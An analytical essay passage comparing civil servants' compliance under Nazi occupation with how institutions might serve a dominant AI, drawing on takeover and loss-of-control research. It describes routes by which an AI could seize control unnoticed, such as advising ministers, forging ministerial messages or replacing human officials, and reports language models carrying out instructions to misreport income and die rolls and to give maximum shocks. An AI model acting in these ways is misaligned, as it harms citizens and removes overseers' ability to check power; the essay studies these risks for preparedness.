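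Bovenkerk writes that many of the Dutch people involved had nothing personal against Jews and no sympathy with the persecutors, and that their cooperation went against principles they would have said they held. He may well be right about how they felt. But an official could reject Nazism, bear Jews no ill will and still give them less weight than other people when he decided what was worth a quarrel with the Germans. When the Dutch secretaries-general decided in October 1940 to stay in office to protect "Dutch interests", they were prepared to let their Jewish colleagues be dismissed, although most of them were Dutch.

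An official's kindness to individuals does not establish why he complied either. In September 1941 a young Jewish mother wrote to Delwaide because Jews could no longer enter Antwerp's parks, and he obtained permission for a non-Jewish person to take her children there. A year later he did nothing to keep his police out of the roundups of Jews.

Van Goethem thinks it is practically impossible to tell how large a part antisemitism played. His best example is the Antwerp policemen who reported colleagues for mistreating Jews during the roundups. The accused men had hit people for walking too slowly and had denied prisoners food and drink, and they were probably antisemites. The policemen who reported them thought this was wrong and may have disliked antisemites, but they had helped to seize the same families.

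The commander of the Antwerp gendarmerie, J. Van Loocke, treated the deportations as routine business in his monthly reports, which had a heading for the supervision of foreigners. In the report for September 1942, he noted the mass deportation of Jews and added that the activity of foreigners had fallen greatly as a result. Under the same heading, he listed two reports against people who had failed to wear the star.

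## Would existing institutions serve a dominant AI in the same way?

Most officials who helped the Germans did not share their aims. They carried out orders that arrived in the usual form, mostly through their own chiefs. Some AI researchers worry about a dominant AI, meaning one or more AI systems that hold effective power over a society's institutions. Could such an AI get ordinary offices to work for it simply because its orders came through normal channels, even if no one there sympathized with it?

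No such AI exists, so any answer is an inference. The occupation suggests that a dominant AI could get ordinary offices to do a good deal of work, especially paperwork, as long as office heads passed on its orders. It is much less clear whether officials would knowingly do for an AI what they did for the Germans.

### Whether officials know who is giving the orders

An AI's control could be harder to notice than an occupying army's. It might act through a minister who follows its advice, or through forged ministerial messages. The nearest wartime parallel is Romsée's order for the red stamp, which the Germans had requested but clerks received as an ordinary ministry circular. Officials who did not know that an order came from an AI would believe they were obeying a human superior. Most would almost certainly obey, since the Paris police obeyed their superiors even when told to arrest families.

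Officials might also know that AI was involved without thinking of it as their ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions, without any seizure of power. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and officials could not tell when they had begun to serve the AI instead.

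If an AI ruled openly, its identity would give officials a reason to refuse. Dutch and Belgian officials knew they were working for the Germans, and this stopped few of them. But they had a legal argument for obeying, because the Hague Regulations set out what an occupying army could do. No treaty does this for an AI, so it would probably need a human government to issue its orders, much as the Germans used the governments of Pétain and Quisling.

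### Do people obey machines?

Experiments on people who know that a machine is instructing them have had mixed results. For *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (2026), Suri, Gächter and Kube recruited 977 Americans online and showed each of them 20 coins, worth ten cents apiece, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Of the participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent of those who read that another user of the recruitment site had chosen it.

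Many people will follow a pointless rule to their own disadvantage, and it makes little difference whether a machine set it. However, following this rule hurt nobody else, so the result is better evidence about clerks filling in forms than about police officers making arrests.

Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński tested obedience to harmful orders with a version of Milgram's experiment in which a robot instructed some participants and a human instructed the others. According to Science in Poland, 90 per cent of participants pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator, and two people in each group withdrew. These figures imply about 20 people per group, so the experiment could detect only a large difference in obedience between the groups.

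Other research suggests that machines have less authority than humans. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people followed an AI supervisor's moral advice less than a human's because they worried less about being judged. In some experiments, employees were also less willing to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. If fear of a superior's judgement helps keep people obedient, a dominant AI would get more cooperation by working through human chiefs. This is an inference, but the Germans also got more cooperation by working through local chiefs. The Amsterdam police, for example, made arrests under Sybren Tulp, a chief they trusted.

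Participants in all these studies could also assume that human researchers were responsible for the machine and would not let it do serious harm. None of the studies tested whether people would obey an AI that no human controlled.

### What would change if AI replaced the officials

A dominant AI might eventually not need human officials at all. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse or leak an order they think illegitimate. It argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, seize power. A leader might openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, a developer might build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys, or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves. Strikes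 would also become ineffective if AI could do the strikers' work. The paper is mainly about human rulers, but an AI that held power itself would benefit from the same change.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and funded the state, elections and oversight boards could survive but have less and less effect on what the state did.

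Both papers treat the state's dependence on people as an important check on power. In occupied Europe this check was weak, and hardly any Dutch public employees refused to sign the Aryan declaration. But it sometimes worked. The Brussels mayors kept their police out of the roundups, and the police in Nancy warned the Jews on an arrest list overnight, so most of them escaped. When Horthy halted the deportations from Hungary, Eichmann had too few men to deport the Jews of Budapest. In each case, someone in charge of other officials refused or obstructed. Amsterdam's policemen had no such chief, yet even they grew reluctant after a few weeks.

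Replacing the officials would end even this limited protection. The Germans needed local help because they were short of staff, but a dominant AI might have no such shortage. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, provided each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A dominant AI might therefore depend on human offices only for a time. The wartime record is most relevant to that period and is weak evidence about what would follow.

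AI systems in official posts might also refuse some orders, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how human agents and four language models carried out people's written instructions in two tasks. One was reporting die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money, and the other was declaring income for tax. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent of them in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did.

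The human agents refused far more often than wartime officials did, but they were strangers working online for small sums, with no superior and no career at stake. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 freely available models in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. Most reached or came close to the highest shock before refusing, even while producing text that expressed distress.

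Köbis and colleagues also found that people requested more dishonesty when they did not have to spell it out. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they instead instructed a machine using a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Wartime superiors also avoided being explicit, as Schuind and Romsée did when the gendarmerie asked them for written orders. A superior with AI subordinates might only have to set a target and leave the methods to them.

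Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. Such systems could be a stronger check than Antwerp's constables were, because every copy might refuse. But a rule to obey the law would have done little to protect Jews in France, where Vichy had made its anti-Jewish measures law. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Whoever controlled the training could presumably remove the rule.

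### The conditions that favoured compliance

Several conditions made it easier for wartime officials to comply, and each could have a counterpart under a dominant AI. The evidence for these counterparts is mostly indirect.

German measures took legal form, and the highest Dutch court treated them as law. Kulveit and colleagues consider it conceivable that governments would use AI to draft and interpret their laws, and an AI's orders could then look just as lawful. The coin experiment suggests that just calling something a rule has some effect, though no one has tested this with a harmful law.

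The Germans also kept the hierarchy of each office intact, so a constable took his orders from the same chief as before. An AI that controlled a few people at the top, or the messages they sent, could also leave everyone below them in place. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 study, describes workplaces where AI assigned the work. Following the system became the default, and deviating from it put workers at a disadvantage. Those low in the hierarchy saw only their own assignments and had little say in how the system coordinated them. These were ordinary jobs, so we cannot tell from the study whether the same people would have done something they thought was wrong.

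Persecution advanced in small steps, from a form to a stamp to a list of addresses. An office might similarly use AI first to summarise files, then to recommend decisions and finally to make them. Staff may have little say in this. A survey by the FDA, a British civil service union, found that employers had consulted only 29 per cent of civil servants about AI at work, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service*. This suggests that consultation is weak, but it isn't evidence of a drift towards harm. Officials can also stop partway, as they did in Brussels, where the city registered its Jews but refused to arrest them.

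The effect of having no superiors is harder to predict. Belgium's ministers were in London, and gendarmes who asked the remaining top officials for guidance got no answer. *From Tool to Agent* found a similar loss on a small scale, where managerial AI displaced the managers and colleagues with whom workers had discussed problems and negotiated exceptions. Without superiors, an official who refused would have no one to protect him the way Vigneron protected his men in Nancy. But the ministers' absence also left Belgian mayors free to refuse, while French officials had a government that told them to comply. Officials under a dominant AI might be better off with no superior than with one who had accepted its rule.

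In 1940 many officials complied because they expected German rule to last. A dominant AI's rule could seem far more permanent. Forethought argues that people who seized power with AI might keep it indefinitely, and that AI could help them make a coup look certain to succeed. No experiment has tested how believing that a regime will last affects officials. Judging by the war, this belief would matter most when institutions first decide whether to cooperate, and less once clerks have a routine.

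### How far the comparison holds

The German administrators were human, and officials bargained with them, got to know them and exploited their rivalries. Reeder and the Sipo-SD disagreed about methods, which gave Belgian offices some room to refuse. A single AI system, or many copies of one, might have no such divisions. It might also lack the professional respect that made daily work with the Germans easier for Dutch ministries. Officials might therefore comply more with an AI than they did with the Germans, or less.

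The Jews were a small minority, and in Belgium and France most of those arrested were foreigners. Officials became much less cooperative when the Germans began taking their sons, neighbours and staff for forced labour. If a dominant AI harmed most of the population, including officials' own families, the record suggests it would meet more resistance than the Germans did when they persecuted the Jews. There would be less reason to expect this resistance if the AI harmed outsiders first, or if each measure harmed most people only slightly.

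Officials in occupied Europe could also hope for liberation, and from 1943 they could expect an Allied victory. Some began to think about how they would answer for their conduct. If an AI controlled every major country, officials would have no outside power to hope for or fear, and they might keep complying for much longer. However, officials in Brussels first refused to make arrests in July 1941, when Germany was winning.

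### Has any government told its officials when to stop?

No government appears to have published instructions telling ordinary officials when to stop carrying out orders if humans lose control of AI. Planning for such an event is at an early stage even among specialists. A study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments had no common framework for the problem and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

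Existing plans and proposals mostly concern emergencies and shutdowns. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, and The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems. None of the proposals had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

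Guidance for civil servants deals with using AI safely. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is for people who design, buy, run or deliver AI products. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that accountable public servants make the final decisions and authorise any action with serious consequences. This could keep a human signature on important orders, but the signature would be meaningful only if the official could refuse and knew when to.

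An instruction to stop work would be difficult to write. Officials would need a way to check whether a person with lawful authority had issued an order, and asking a superior would not help if the superior was taking orders from the AI. Stopping work could also hurt the public. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in 1944, the Germans responded by blocking food shipments. Gruetzemacher expects the same difficulty with emergency shutdowns, since containing a hostile AI might mean cutting off data centres, networks or even electricity. He recommends securing food, medicine and backup power in advance, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the population could survive it. Officials would probably also be more willing to stop work if they knew this.

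The instruction would also have to be public, because clerks and police officers cannot follow rules they have never seen. The Dutch government had a secret one in 1937.
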